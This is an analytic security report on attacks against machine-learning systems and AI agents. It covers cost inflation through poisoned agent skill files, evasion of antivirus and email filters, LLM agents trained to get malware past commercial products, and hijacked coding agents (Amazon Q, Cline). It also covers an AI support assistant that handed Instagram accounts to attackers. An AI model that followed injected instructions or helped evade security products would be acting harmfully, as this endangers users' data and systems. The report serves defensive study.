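Attackers can still inflate costs when the length of each answer is capped. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack through an agent's tools that spreads the extra work over many turns, so the total output can reach the cap multiplied by the number of turns. In tests on six language models, the cost rose sharply while the agents still completed most of their tasks, so users may see nothing wrong, as with decoy problems.

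Kumar and colleagues found large differences between coding agents. They planted decoys in project documentation, in code and in skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. The decoys in skill files had the largest effect.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, poisoned skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |
| Codex | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
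| OpenCode | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |

Every finished program passed all its tests. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times, but its results and conclusion give 12.7.) Codex and Claude Code also wrote about four times as much visible output, partly because agents created extra files to solve the decoys. Counting only reasoning tokens would therefore understate the cost.

These experiments used synthetic projects. Agents in everyday use have more tools and may recover from errors in ways that save or waste money. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, notes that there is little evidence from real deployments about attacks through third-party skills. It adds that researchers rarely report cost separately from task success and the attack's visibility.

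In July 2026 MITRE added advice to limit an agent's steps, retries, tool calls, parallel tasks, delegations and spending across a whole workflow. These limits are better than limits on each call because they catch costs that build up slowly.

Limits on tool calls can also be expensive for legitimate users. If a research task needs 60 calls and the limit is 50, the user may pay for 50 calls and get nothing. It is usually better for the agent to stop at the limit, save its work and ask whether to continue, but that doesn't help when it is running overnight with nobody there to answer.

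If all customers share one monthly spending limit, an attacker who uses it up causes an outage for all of them as well as an inflated bill. Separate limits for each customer confine the damage to one account, but they make it harder to accommodate a customer with a sudden legitimate need.

Attackers can sometimes cause a denial of service through the code that a model writes. MathGPT was a public web app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematics questions into Python code, which the app then ran. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp found prompts that made the app run other code. According to MITRE, he carried out a denial-of-service attack and obtained the app's GPT-3 access key. He could have brought down the app or used up its query budget.

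MITRE classifies the case as an exercise. Stumpp reported the weaknesses to the developers, who blocked certain prompts and replaced the key. A token limit would have done little, because a very short program can run forever. The app needed to limit how long the code could run, and to run it somewhere that couldn't read the key.

### False alarms and blocked users

A system can also fail its users while its servers run normally. The manufacturer's poisoned spam filter, for example, sent genuine invoices to the junk folder.

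*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a real filter, SpamBayes. After training on spam packed with ordinary words, the filter blocked legitimate mail of every kind. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make it useless. A more focused version of the attack used words likely to appear in one particular message, and stopped the victim from receiving it.

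The broad attack is easier to notice because users soon find that much of their mail is missing. The focused attack may block a single bid for a contract, and the recipient might never know the bid existed. The best indicator of an attack is the number of legitimate messages in the junk folder, which somebody has to check by hand.

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains the filter with and without the message, compares the results on mail that people have already sorted, and excludes the message from training if it makes the filter worse. This works against the broad attack but not the focused one, whose target is a future message that isn't in the test. Testing takes a lot of extra training, and it may exclude unusual but legitimate messages that the filter needs to learn from.

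False alarms can overload people much as requests that need a lot of computation overload a server. Suppose two security analysts each work eight hours a day and need six minutes to check an alert. Together they can clear 160 alerts a day. If they normally receive 100, they are busy 63% of the time. An attacker who causes 80 more a day raises their workload to 113% of capacity, and they fall behind by 20 alerts a day. They may respond by checking each alert less carefully, which could be what the attacker wants.

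The VirusTotal case shows how somebody could produce such alerts in bulk. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, and security companies use the files to improve their products. According to MITRE's 2020 record, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time and had identical compile times. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had used the program metame to produce mutated copies of one original file.

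Some of the copies were harmless because they couldn't run, but detection systems still classified them as ransomware. A product trained on them might start to flag harmless files that looked similar. The copies could also make one ransomware family seem more common than it was and draw analysts away from real threats. It is unclear which of these effects the unknown uploader wanted, or how much work the copies caused.

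Grouping similar files would have reduced the load, since an analyst could check one copy instead of hundreds. But an attacker could hide working ransomware among the harmless copies in a group. Analysts can limit that risk by testing a few files from each group and separately checking any that run.

The same problem arises when people have to approve an AI agent's actions. MITRE recommends matching the amount of oversight to the possible consequences, with little review for minor, repetitive actions and more for dangerous ones. This gives an attacker fewer ways to waste staff time. But nobody looks closely at the minor actions, so the operator has to identify them correctly.

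### Stolen access and computing power

An attacker who wants free computation benefits from keeping the victim's service working. The requests may come from a valid account and look ordinary, so the victim often doesn't discover the attack until the bill arrives.

MITRE's case study on LLM jacking, the use of other people's language model accounts, comes from the security company Sysdig. Criminals used stolen credentials to enter cloud accounts and find out which models were available. They then set up a relay that let other criminals use the models. Sysdig estimated that, in the worst case, unauthorised use of a single model, Anthropic's Claude 2, could cost the victim $46,000 a day.

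In February 2025 Microsoft publicly named several members of a group it calls Storm-2139, which it was suing in the United States. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials that had leaked publicly and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's. The group then weakened the services' safeguards and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. The attack therefore harmed the people in the images, who may never have used the services, as well as stealing computation.

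Attackers can also take over the machines that run AI systems. Ray, an open-source framework for running AI work across many computers, accepts jobs without checking who sent them, and its default settings may leave it open to the internet. In a campaign called ShadowRay, attackers used exposed machines for their own purposes and could steal information from them. The security company Oligo found that the campaign had lasted at least seven months.

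Oligo estimated that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion. That is the value of the hardware, so analysts shouldn't record it as the victims' loss. To estimate the loss, they would need to know how long attackers used each machine, what that time would have cost and what work the owners had to delay.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of the five weaknesses reported to it. It said the fifth, a missing identity check, was a design decision because users should run Ray only on a protected network. Because this weakness was disputed, some automated scanners didn't report it, so a company could have passed a scan while anyone on the internet could run programs on its machines.

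Under MITRE's definitions, these attackers were hijacking resources, not harvesting costs, because they wanted the computing power for themselves. The victim's bill could be the same in both cases, but the distinction helps predict what the attacker will do next. A hijacker who loses access will lose interest and probably look for another account. Someone who wants to hurt the victim may switch methods, for example by sending expensive questions through the public website. A hijacker also has a reason to stay below the level of use that triggers an alert, which someone trying to cause a large bill eventually has to exceed.

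The operator may not know the attacker's intent at first, so the immediate response should be to cancel the stolen key, shut down any unknown jobs and keep the logs, whatever the attacker's intent. Cancelling a key also breaks every legitimate program that uses it, which can cause a short outage. Giving each program a separate key with its own spending limit makes this much less disruptive, because the operator can cancel the stolen key and leave the other programs running.

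## Bypassing security products

A security product may give no sign that an attacker has bypassed it. An antivirus program can label a malicious file harmless while it keeps scanning and its servers respond normally. Email filters and identity checks can fail in the same way, and some of the largest confirmed losses from attacks on machine learning come from identity checks.

### From a score to a decision

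In most detectors that use machine learning, the software first measures features of a file, such as its size, the text inside it and the system functions it uses, and the model combines these features into a score. A separate rule then compares the score with a threshold, and the product allows files on one side and blocks files on the other. Some products also hold files whose scores fall in a middle band until a person has reviewed them.

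The vendor's choice of threshold depends on how rare malware is. Suppose a company's computers handle 10 million harmless files and 10,000 malicious ones in a year. If the product wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless files, staff lose access to 10,000 legitimate files, as many as there are malicious ones. The vendor can cut that to 1,000 by requiring stronger evidence before the product blocks a file, but then more malware gets through.

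Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, describe a decade of malware research at a US government laboratory. They explain that antivirus makers try to keep false alarms rare because home users abandon a product that keeps interrupting them. An investigator who already believes that a computer is infected can tolerate more false alarms, and a list of files ranked by score helps her more than a yes or a no.

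An attacker only has to move a malicious file's score across the detection threshold, not make the file look perfectly innocent. The score has to move less if the vendor has set the threshold to keep false alarms low.

When an attacker bypasses a security product, the vendor usually loses little, apart from some reputation if people find out. The harm falls on whoever relied on the product's decision, such as the company whose computers run the ransomware or the benefits office that pays an impostor. These victims may not realise for months that the product made a mistake. A missed file produces no alert, just like a harmless one, so the number of threats a product has blocked doesn't show how many it missed. A bypass may also do no harm if nobody opens the file.

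### Cylance and the online game

On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a simple way to bypass the antivirus product of Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product calculated about 7,000 features for each program and turned them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign).

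The researchers also found a second model that compared each program with a few dozen known families, some trusted and some banned. If the program was close enough to one of them, the second model's verdict replaced the main model's. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added these exceptions as a quick way to correct the main model's mistakes.

The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the trusted families, but soon gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. The list was more useful as a clue because it included a popular online game. The researchers suspected that Cylance had later retrained the main model to stop misclassifying that game. If so, the model might now score anything that resembled the game too favourably.

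The security product's main model gave a great deal of weight to pieces of text inside a program, and text from a particular game counted strongly in a program's favour. Malware with this text added still worked, but the model scored it as benign. Adding the text raised one password-stealing tool's score from −852 to 999.

MITRE ATLAS instead attributes the bypass to the second model overriding the first, but Skylight Cyber's own account doesn't support that. The cause matters for Cylance's repair, because removing only the override would have left the main model just as biased.

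Holt and Raff made a similar mistake in their early work. They trained a detector on harmless files taken only from a clean installation of Windows, and the model learned to look for Microsoft's copyright notice. In the field, it labelled everything as malware. In both cases the model had learned a sign that often accompanies harmless files but has nothing to do with whether a file is harmful. An attacker can copy such a sign with almost no effort.

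Reports differ widely on how often the Cylance bypass worked. Skylight Cyber tested 384 malicious files from online repositories, and 340 of them (88.54%) passed after the researchers strengthened the disguise by adding the text more than once. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a figure of over 83%, which probably comes from the weaker version. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Cylance and the researchers may have tested different files. CERT/CC points out that a bypass takes an attacker little effort at either rate.

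BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July that this was "not a universal bypass". It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that the product had other defences, including memory and script controls. Skylight Cyber had run some of its modified files on machines with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped them. The disagreement is partly over the word "universal". The method failed on 44 of 384 files, so it isn't literally universal, but Skylight Cyber meant that one disguise worked on most malware without tailoring, and BlackBerry's reply doesn't refute that.

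BlackBerry's fix added checks for tampering to the software that extracts the features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the published version of the attack but doubted that it would stop similar ones, because the thousands of remaining features were almost certainly enough for an attacker to exploit.

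By September, whether customers were safe depended on which edition they had. On 6 September, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the latest version of the business product. A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and said it had been unable to check the business edition. Home users are less likely to have a second security product to catch what the first misses.

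Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight Cyber for not warning BlackBerry before publishing. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the two researchers didn't regard their finding as a software vulnerability. They withheld the name of the game until September, but this was a modest safeguard. The analysis, bypass and write-up had taken them about a week in total, so somebody else could presumably have repeated the work.

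### Practising against a copy

Skylight Cyber could study Cylance in private because the product ran on the researchers' own computer and wrote detailed scores to a log. Proofpoint's email filter ran on other people's mail servers, but it put its scores in each message's headers, the technical part of an email that most readers never see.

According to MITRE ATLAS, researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores, which ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. They used the scores to train a copy of the model, and from the copy they learned what made a message look safe. They then wrote malicious emails that received good scores from the real filter.

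A score helps an attacker much more than a yes or a no. If he changes one word and the score rises from 400 to 430, he knows that the change helped, even if the filter would have blocked both versions. With only a verdict, he couldn't tell which version came closer to passing. Hiding the scores makes his learning much slower, but it also makes it harder for a mail administrator to find out why the filter blocked a customer's message.

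It is less certain that the malicious emails would have reached anyone. MITRE ATLAS treats the good scores as a bypass of the whole system. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, claims only that an attacker could obtain better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) stresses that the model is one spam detector, which customers commonly use together with a service that combines several scores. An email could therefore do well with the detector and still fail on the combined score.

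The flaw's official severity score hardly reflects the harm a bypass could do to email recipients. Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, lists the score as 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The score includes a small loss of confidentiality, for the information that leaked from the filter, but not harm to someone who opens a malicious email.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tested one of its own malware detection models in 2021. Software on the customer's computer extracted the features of a file and sent them to Kaspersky's servers, where the model ran. An attacker with a copy of that software could therefore learn which features mattered without seeing the model. Kaspersky's researchers found that this was enough to get most of their modified malware past the model. As with Proofpoint, they had defeated one model but not necessarily the whole product.

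Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks carried out two tests on detectors that examine network traffic instead of files. For the first, they trained a model on about 60 million web request headers. It caught about 99% of malicious traffic and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of harmless traffic. After the researchers altered some malicious requests, the target detector classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

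The second test concerned botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Malware on these computers often finds its controller by generating long lists of web addresses and trying them one after another, so some detectors are designed to recognise addresses generated by a program. The researchers ran a publicly available detector on about 50 million addresses from 64 botnet families, and it detected more than 70% of the addresses in only 16 families. When they made one small change to each address in those 16 families, the detection rate fell below 25% in all of them.

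That is a dramatic fall, but the target was a public research model, and no customer was relying on it. It had also done poorly on the other 48 families before anyone attacked it. The drop may matter less in practice than it seems to, because an infected computer tries many addresses. If the detector still recognises 25% of them and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all of the first 20 is

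0.75^20 = 0.003

so it would almost certainly notice something. At a detection rate of 5%, however, the chance of missing all 20 is 36%. "Below 25%" covers both cases, so an analyst would need the exact rate to work out what the attack achieved.

### Identity checks

An identity check is a security product that screens people instead of files. The harm from a failed check is usually easier to measure in money than the harm from a missed virus, because the impostor typically wants to steal from whatever the check protects.

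In the Shanghai tax fraud, two people got past the local tax system's face recognition service. MITRE ATLAS records that they bought other people's personal details and high-quality photographs on a black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos. The service accepted the videos as live people. The pair could then send invoices to supposed clients through the tax system, and the fraud came to $77 million. That sum could be either the face value of the invoices or the money that victims lost, and the losses may be much smaller than the face value.

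ID.me checks identities for American government agencies by comparing a photograph on an identity document with a selfie. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man used it to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities. According to MITRE ATLAS, he received at least $3.4 million. His forged driving licences carried the stolen names but showed his own face, in disguise, so they matched his selfies.

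The face matching may have worked correctly in both cases. The Shanghai videos showed the faces of the people whose identities the fraudsters were using, and the man in California was the man on the licence. The Shanghai system failed to establish that a live person was in front of the camera, and ID.me failed to recognise forged documents, so a more accurate face matcher would not have stopped either fraud.

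The losses also fell on different people. California paid out the benefits, and the people whose names the man had used may have had to prove that they hadn't claimed them. ID.me had made the decision that everybody else relied on, but its direct loss was presumably small by comparison.

By 2025, deepfakes (convincing fake images or videos made with AI) had made this kind of impersonation a standard concern for anyone running a face check. MITRE added deepfake detection to its recommended defences in November 2025, with biometric checks as the main example, and revised the entry in April 2026. MITRE suggests looking for unnatural facial movements, mismatched sound and flaws in individual pixels, and analysing signs such as blinking and eye movement. Blinking alone is a weak test, because the software used in Shanghai could make a photograph blink years before MITRE wrote its advice.

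A deepfake detector is itself a model that produces a score, which is compared with a threshold. If its owner sets a strict threshold, it rejects real people who have poor cameras or bad lighting. At a benefits office, some of them will urgently need the money. An office that handles a million honest claims a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them has 10,000 claims to check by hand.

Estimates of face-check fraud in 2025 and 2026 need the same care as the Shanghai figure, because attempts, accepted accounts and stolen money are three different quantities. Companies that sell deepfake detection can count attempts most easily. That count includes fake faces that a check rejected, which cost the victims nothing, whereas a single accepted face may have let a thief empty an account.

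### Tests against current antivirus products

The Cylance example is old, and antivirus software has changed a good deal since then. Business products now commonly include endpoint detection and response, which monitors what programs do while they run as well as examining their files. Attackers can now also use language models to write and rewrite malware.

In 2025 the security company Outflank trained a small language model to write programs that would get malicious code past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reports that the trained model succeeded about 8% of the time. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes the method as reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are graded and it gradually shifts towards whatever earned good grades. The grades depended partly on Microsoft's product. The researcher,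 Kyle Avery, told Windows Central that before training, perhaps one attempt in a thousand produced working malware, and that malware did not evade detection.

The Tom's Hardware headline mentions three months of training, but Avery's slides in *Training Specialist Models* (2025) list 69 hours of computing on eight high-end processors, costing about $1,350, so the three months must include a lot of preparation.

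A success rate of 8% sounds low, but an attacker needs only one program that works. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, 30 attempts would give

1 − 0.92^30 = 0.92

or a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker with his own copy of the product can make those attempts in private. The victim's copy would then meet only the program that passed.

Later tests found much higher bypass rates. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutate to Bypass*, tested a system of cooperating AI agents against seven commercial products, and it got past all of them at least some of the time. Its highest success rates were 90% against Windows Defender and 86.7% against Trend Micro's antivirus. Giving the agents an organised collection of published security knowledge raised the success rates of small open models from between 27% and 53% to between 43% and 83%. One month later the products had caught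 up only slightly. The rate against Defender had fallen from 87.8% to 76.7%, and the rate against Elastic from 20.0% to 18.9%.

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a November test in which five inexpensive AI models tried to get three malicious payloads past six security products. Each of the 90 runs paired one model with one payload and one product, and allowed up to ten rounds of attempts. The models succeeded in 71 runs (79%), whereas the products had blocked 15 of 18 attempts with unmodified payloads. Bitdefender was the hardest to get past. The models succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs against it, compared with 66 of 75 against the other five products.

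Elastic stopped about 80% of the samples in *Mutate to Bypass*, but four of the five models in *BypassGym* got past it with every payload. Different ways of counting could explain most of this gap. *Mutate to Bypass* reports how many samples passed, while *BypassGym* counts a run as a success if any of its attempts passes. If each attempt had a 20% chance of passing, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. The two tests also used different AI models, and the attempts weren't independent, because the agents learned from their failures.

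In *BypassGym*, the agents improved when they received detailed reports on what had happened to a failed program, but not when they were told only whether a program had passed or failed. This fits the Proofpoint case, where the leaked scores made the copy possible.

*BypassGym* also counts a run as a success if the product raised an alarm but didn't stop the program. That is reasonable for a home user, who may ignore the alarm or never see it. At a company with analysts on duty day and night, somebody could see the same alarm and disconnect the computer within minutes. The 79% therefore overstates the danger to such a company, by an amount that depends on how many of the 71 successes set off an alarm and how quickly the analysts respond.

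Products seem to be better at detecting slightly altered copies of existing malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several automatic tools to modify malicious files and submitted the results to VirusTotal, which at the time combined 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted the modifications well, but some were less robust, and certain other engines were highly vulnerable. A customer can't assume that a result for one product applies to another.

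Some malware now also carries a prompt injection, which is text intended to make an AI security product classify the file as harmless.

### How real attackers get through

Most academic research on evasion uses gradients. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would move the model's score, so an attacker who can calculate it knows what to change. To calculate it, the attacker needs the parameters of the model or of a good copy.

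Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use gradients to attack machine learning systems. They found no such incident in the AI Incident Database. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

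However, the sample contained only pages that the model was unsure about. A really good gradient attack would make the model confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the experts. The data are good evidence of how attackers nearly fool the detector, but weaker evidence of how they completely fool it. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful than their title suggests. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

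An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and relying on expertise is often cheaper than computing an attack mathematically. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers rarely consider these costs. Only three of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in dollars.

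The confirmed frauds support this argument. The Shanghai pair bought photographs, and the man in California forged licences. In another MITRE ATLAS case, a red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team trained a substitute model, calculated a pattern that would confuse it, and used a printed copy to make the real service misidentify people. This took far more specialised skill than either fraud.

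But the two frauds came to about $80 million without anyone using gradients to optimise an attack. An analyst can reasonably give less weight to mathematically optimised attacks when she estimates what criminals will do next year, but she shouldn't conclude that they won't attack products based on machine learning.

The evidence hadn't changed much by May 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It points out that outsiders can't normally see the model or send it test queries, so simple changes made blindly are more practical.

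Gradients did work against one real product, Gmail. Google used a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right specialised scanner. Google had also published the model, so an attacker could download it and calculate gradients on his own computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a file fooled the model 90% of the time and left the file working normally. With Google's permission, they then sent one malicious document through Gmail to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. The attack needed some favourable conditions because the document also had to pass Gmail's other checks. No criminal is known to have done this, but it suggests that gradients become practical when a company publishes the model that protects it.

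The AI agents in the 2026 tests didn't need gradients. They wrote a program, saw whether the product stopped it, and tried again, much as a human attacker would but with less human effort. Reports suggest that criminals have started to do the same. *BypassGym* cites a Google report on malware that used a language model to rewrite its code to avoid detection, and an Anthropic report on a criminal with only basic programming skills who used an AI model to develop ransomware and sell it. Aviatrix, a security vendor, describes an unidentified attacker who used AI coding tools to refine malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft in a private test environment. These reports show that attackers are trying this, but not how often a product would have stopped the malware without the AI's help.

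### What a second layer is worth

The usual advice after a bypass is to add another layer of defense. In its notice on Cylance, for example, CERT/CC recommends that an email server or web proxy also check files before they reach a computer. We can calculate how much this helps for an imaginary company that receives 10,000 malicious files a year.

Its antivirus product catches 99% of them and misses 100. Then somebody publishes a universal bypass, and 5% of the malicious files start to carry it. All 500 of those get through, along with 1% of the other 9,500:

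500 + 0.01 × 9,500 = 595

So the company misses almost six times as many malicious files as before, even though only 5% of attackers have changed anything. The product still catches 94% of all malicious files, and an annual report that gave only that figure would make the problem look small.

An imperfect bypass can also have this effect. At Skylight Cyber's rate of 88.54%, the company would miss about 538 files, and at Cylance's own 50%, it would miss 345. The number of attackers who adopt the method matters about as much. If only 1% of files carried a perfect bypass, the company would miss 199.

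Now the company adds a second layer that catches 80% of whatever reaches it. If the second layer's mistakes are independent of the first layer's, it misses 20% of the 595 files, or 119. That is close to the 100 files the company missed before the bypass appeared. However, the second layer would have cut those 100 files to 20, so the bypass still increases the number of missed files about sixfold.

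Independence is a strong assumption. A second layer with the same weakness will also let through the 500 files that carry the bypass, so it can help only with the other 95.

| Second layer | Bypass files missed | Other files missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| Independent: catches 80% of both groups | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| Partly shares the weakness: catches 40% of bypass files | 300 | 19 | 319 |
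| Fully shares the weakness: catches no bypass files | 500 | 19 | 519 |

In the last case, the second layer stops 76 files instead of 476. The company would have had no reason to suspect this before the bypass appeared, because the layer would have caught 80 of the 100 files that the first one missed, as promised.

Layers can share a weakness, for example because two products learned from the same collection of files and picked up the same misleading signs, or because two brands license the same scanning engine. Holt and Raff's detector was less accurate than commercial antivirus, but they found that some customers wanted it anyway because it examined files in an unusual way and so made different mistakes. A group of detectors improves most when its members make different mistakes.

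Security layers can also depend on the same earlier step. Gmail had specialised scanners for different file types, and Magika helped determine which one examined an attachment. When Magika misidentified a malicious document's type, the scanner that would have recognised it never received it, so better scanners would not have stopped the attack.

Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, makes this kind of failure less likely. Its first layers try to stop large-scale attacks, such as one person sending thousands of test messages, and the system uses deep learning mainly on the few events that reach the last layer. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods. The system also doesn't respond immediately, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn which layer stopped him.

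If a company has malware samples that got past its first security layer, it can test whether the second layer shares the weakness by running the samples through it and comparing the detection rate with the vendor's advertised rate. If the second layer normally catches 80% of malware but catches only 30% of these samples, the company should use 30% in its estimates. It should repeat the test periodically with new samples, because a new bypass may exploit a weakness that earlier ones didn't.

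Every extra layer also blocks some legitimate files. If the second layer wrongly blocks 0.01% of the company's 10 million legitimate files, staff lose up to 1,000 more files a year. The layer also catches 476 malicious files if the two layers are independent, or 76 if they aren't. It is probably worth adding if it catches 476. It could still be worth adding if it catches 76 and one of those would have shut the company down, but spending the money on fixing the first layer might do more good.

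After the research on Magika, Google deployed a version in Gmail that was harder to fool and differed from the public one. Nasr and colleagues estimate that even a well-resourced attacker would have to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

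## Destroyed data and compromised machines when an AI agent is hijacked

A hijacked AI agent can do damage itself because a program carries out its output, whereas a security product that makes a mistake lets somebody else's malware or fraud through. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make a chatbot write "delete all the files" only produces text, but if the same model is connected to a command line, the computer deletes the files.

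A hijacked agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. An agent that can only read a bus timetable might embarrass its operator with offensive output, but one with an administrator's password could wipe a company's servers, however polite its output. OWASP calls the weakness that allows such damage excessive agency and attributes it to excessive functions, permissions and autonomy. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications.

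Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten, although OWASP notes that it wouldn't make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that few clean successes reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if practitioners overrated the threat. The evidence on agents is improving. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP's latest review of agent security cites vendor advisories and breach reports, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats.

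### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor VS Code. On 13 July 2025 an attacker put malicious code into the extension's public source files. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions, and that the code then went into a release automatically. That release, version 1.84.0, came out on 17 July.

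According to MITRE, the code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent on the programmer's computer and instruct it to delete the user's files, then any cloud servers, stored data and user accounts it could reach. The code also switched off the agent's requests for approval. The agent would have used whatever AWS accounts the computer was already set up for, so the attacker didn't need anyone's cloud password.

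AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in any service or customer environment. Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 received the code, but AWS doesn't say how many people that was. The extension's total number of installs would be too high an estimate, since not everyone would have updated that week.

AWS's first account was less complete. On 23 July AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue hadn't affected end users. Two days later it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and reached customers' machines. AWS reported no damage in either version. Analysts who cite a company's bulletin should note which version they read.

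MITRE lists the case as an incident because a real attacker carried it out. It is nearly useless as a guide to likely losses, because a mistake in the malicious code protected the customers, and another attacker may avoid such a mistake by testing the code first.

### Cline, February 2026

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, another coding assistant, set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub, which hosts Cline's source code. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands.

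The agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a new version, but it shared temporary storage with a nightly job that could publish. An attacker who controlled the agent could obtain the publishing credentials through that storage. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong token, so an exposed one still worked.

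On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public library of software packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, dates the exposure from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity. The altered version installed OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent, without asking. Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some of the downloads clearly did install it.

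Cline found that nobody had accessed user data, and it describes OpenClaw as harmless, which is a little generous. In its own threat model, *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, the OpenClaw project rates the remaining risk of unauthorised command execution as critical when users turn off the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent normally runs. Still, an unwanted program that users can remove is a minor harm compared with what the attacker could have done with the token, such as shipping software that copied every user's passwords.

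It is also unclear how this attacker got the token. Cline explains how someone could have obtained it through the agent, but doesn't identify who did so or when. Prompt injection was probably the first step.

In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component of dozens of agent frameworks, was available for three hours. Help Net Security reports that it was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because automated build systems also download packages, sometimes many times a day.

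### Instagram accounts, April to May 2026

Meta introduced an AI support assistant in March 2026 with the power to resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers asked the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attackers used the code to reset the password.

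The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. The true number is probably lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, Meta calls that state's count of 37 an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners.

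Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House's dormant account and a senior US Space Force sergeant's account. They also boasted of taking short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. That figure is the thieves' asking price, so it doesn't measure what the owners lost. The attackers could have accessed private messages and dates of birth, but Meta didn't know whether anyone had looked at them.

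This may not have been prompt injection. Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and that a bug in separate code meant the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, the attackers made ordinary requests and the system granted them. A more cautious model might have refused some of these requests, but the reliable fix is to add the missing check. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, stayed safe even though the assistant had sent out the reset code.

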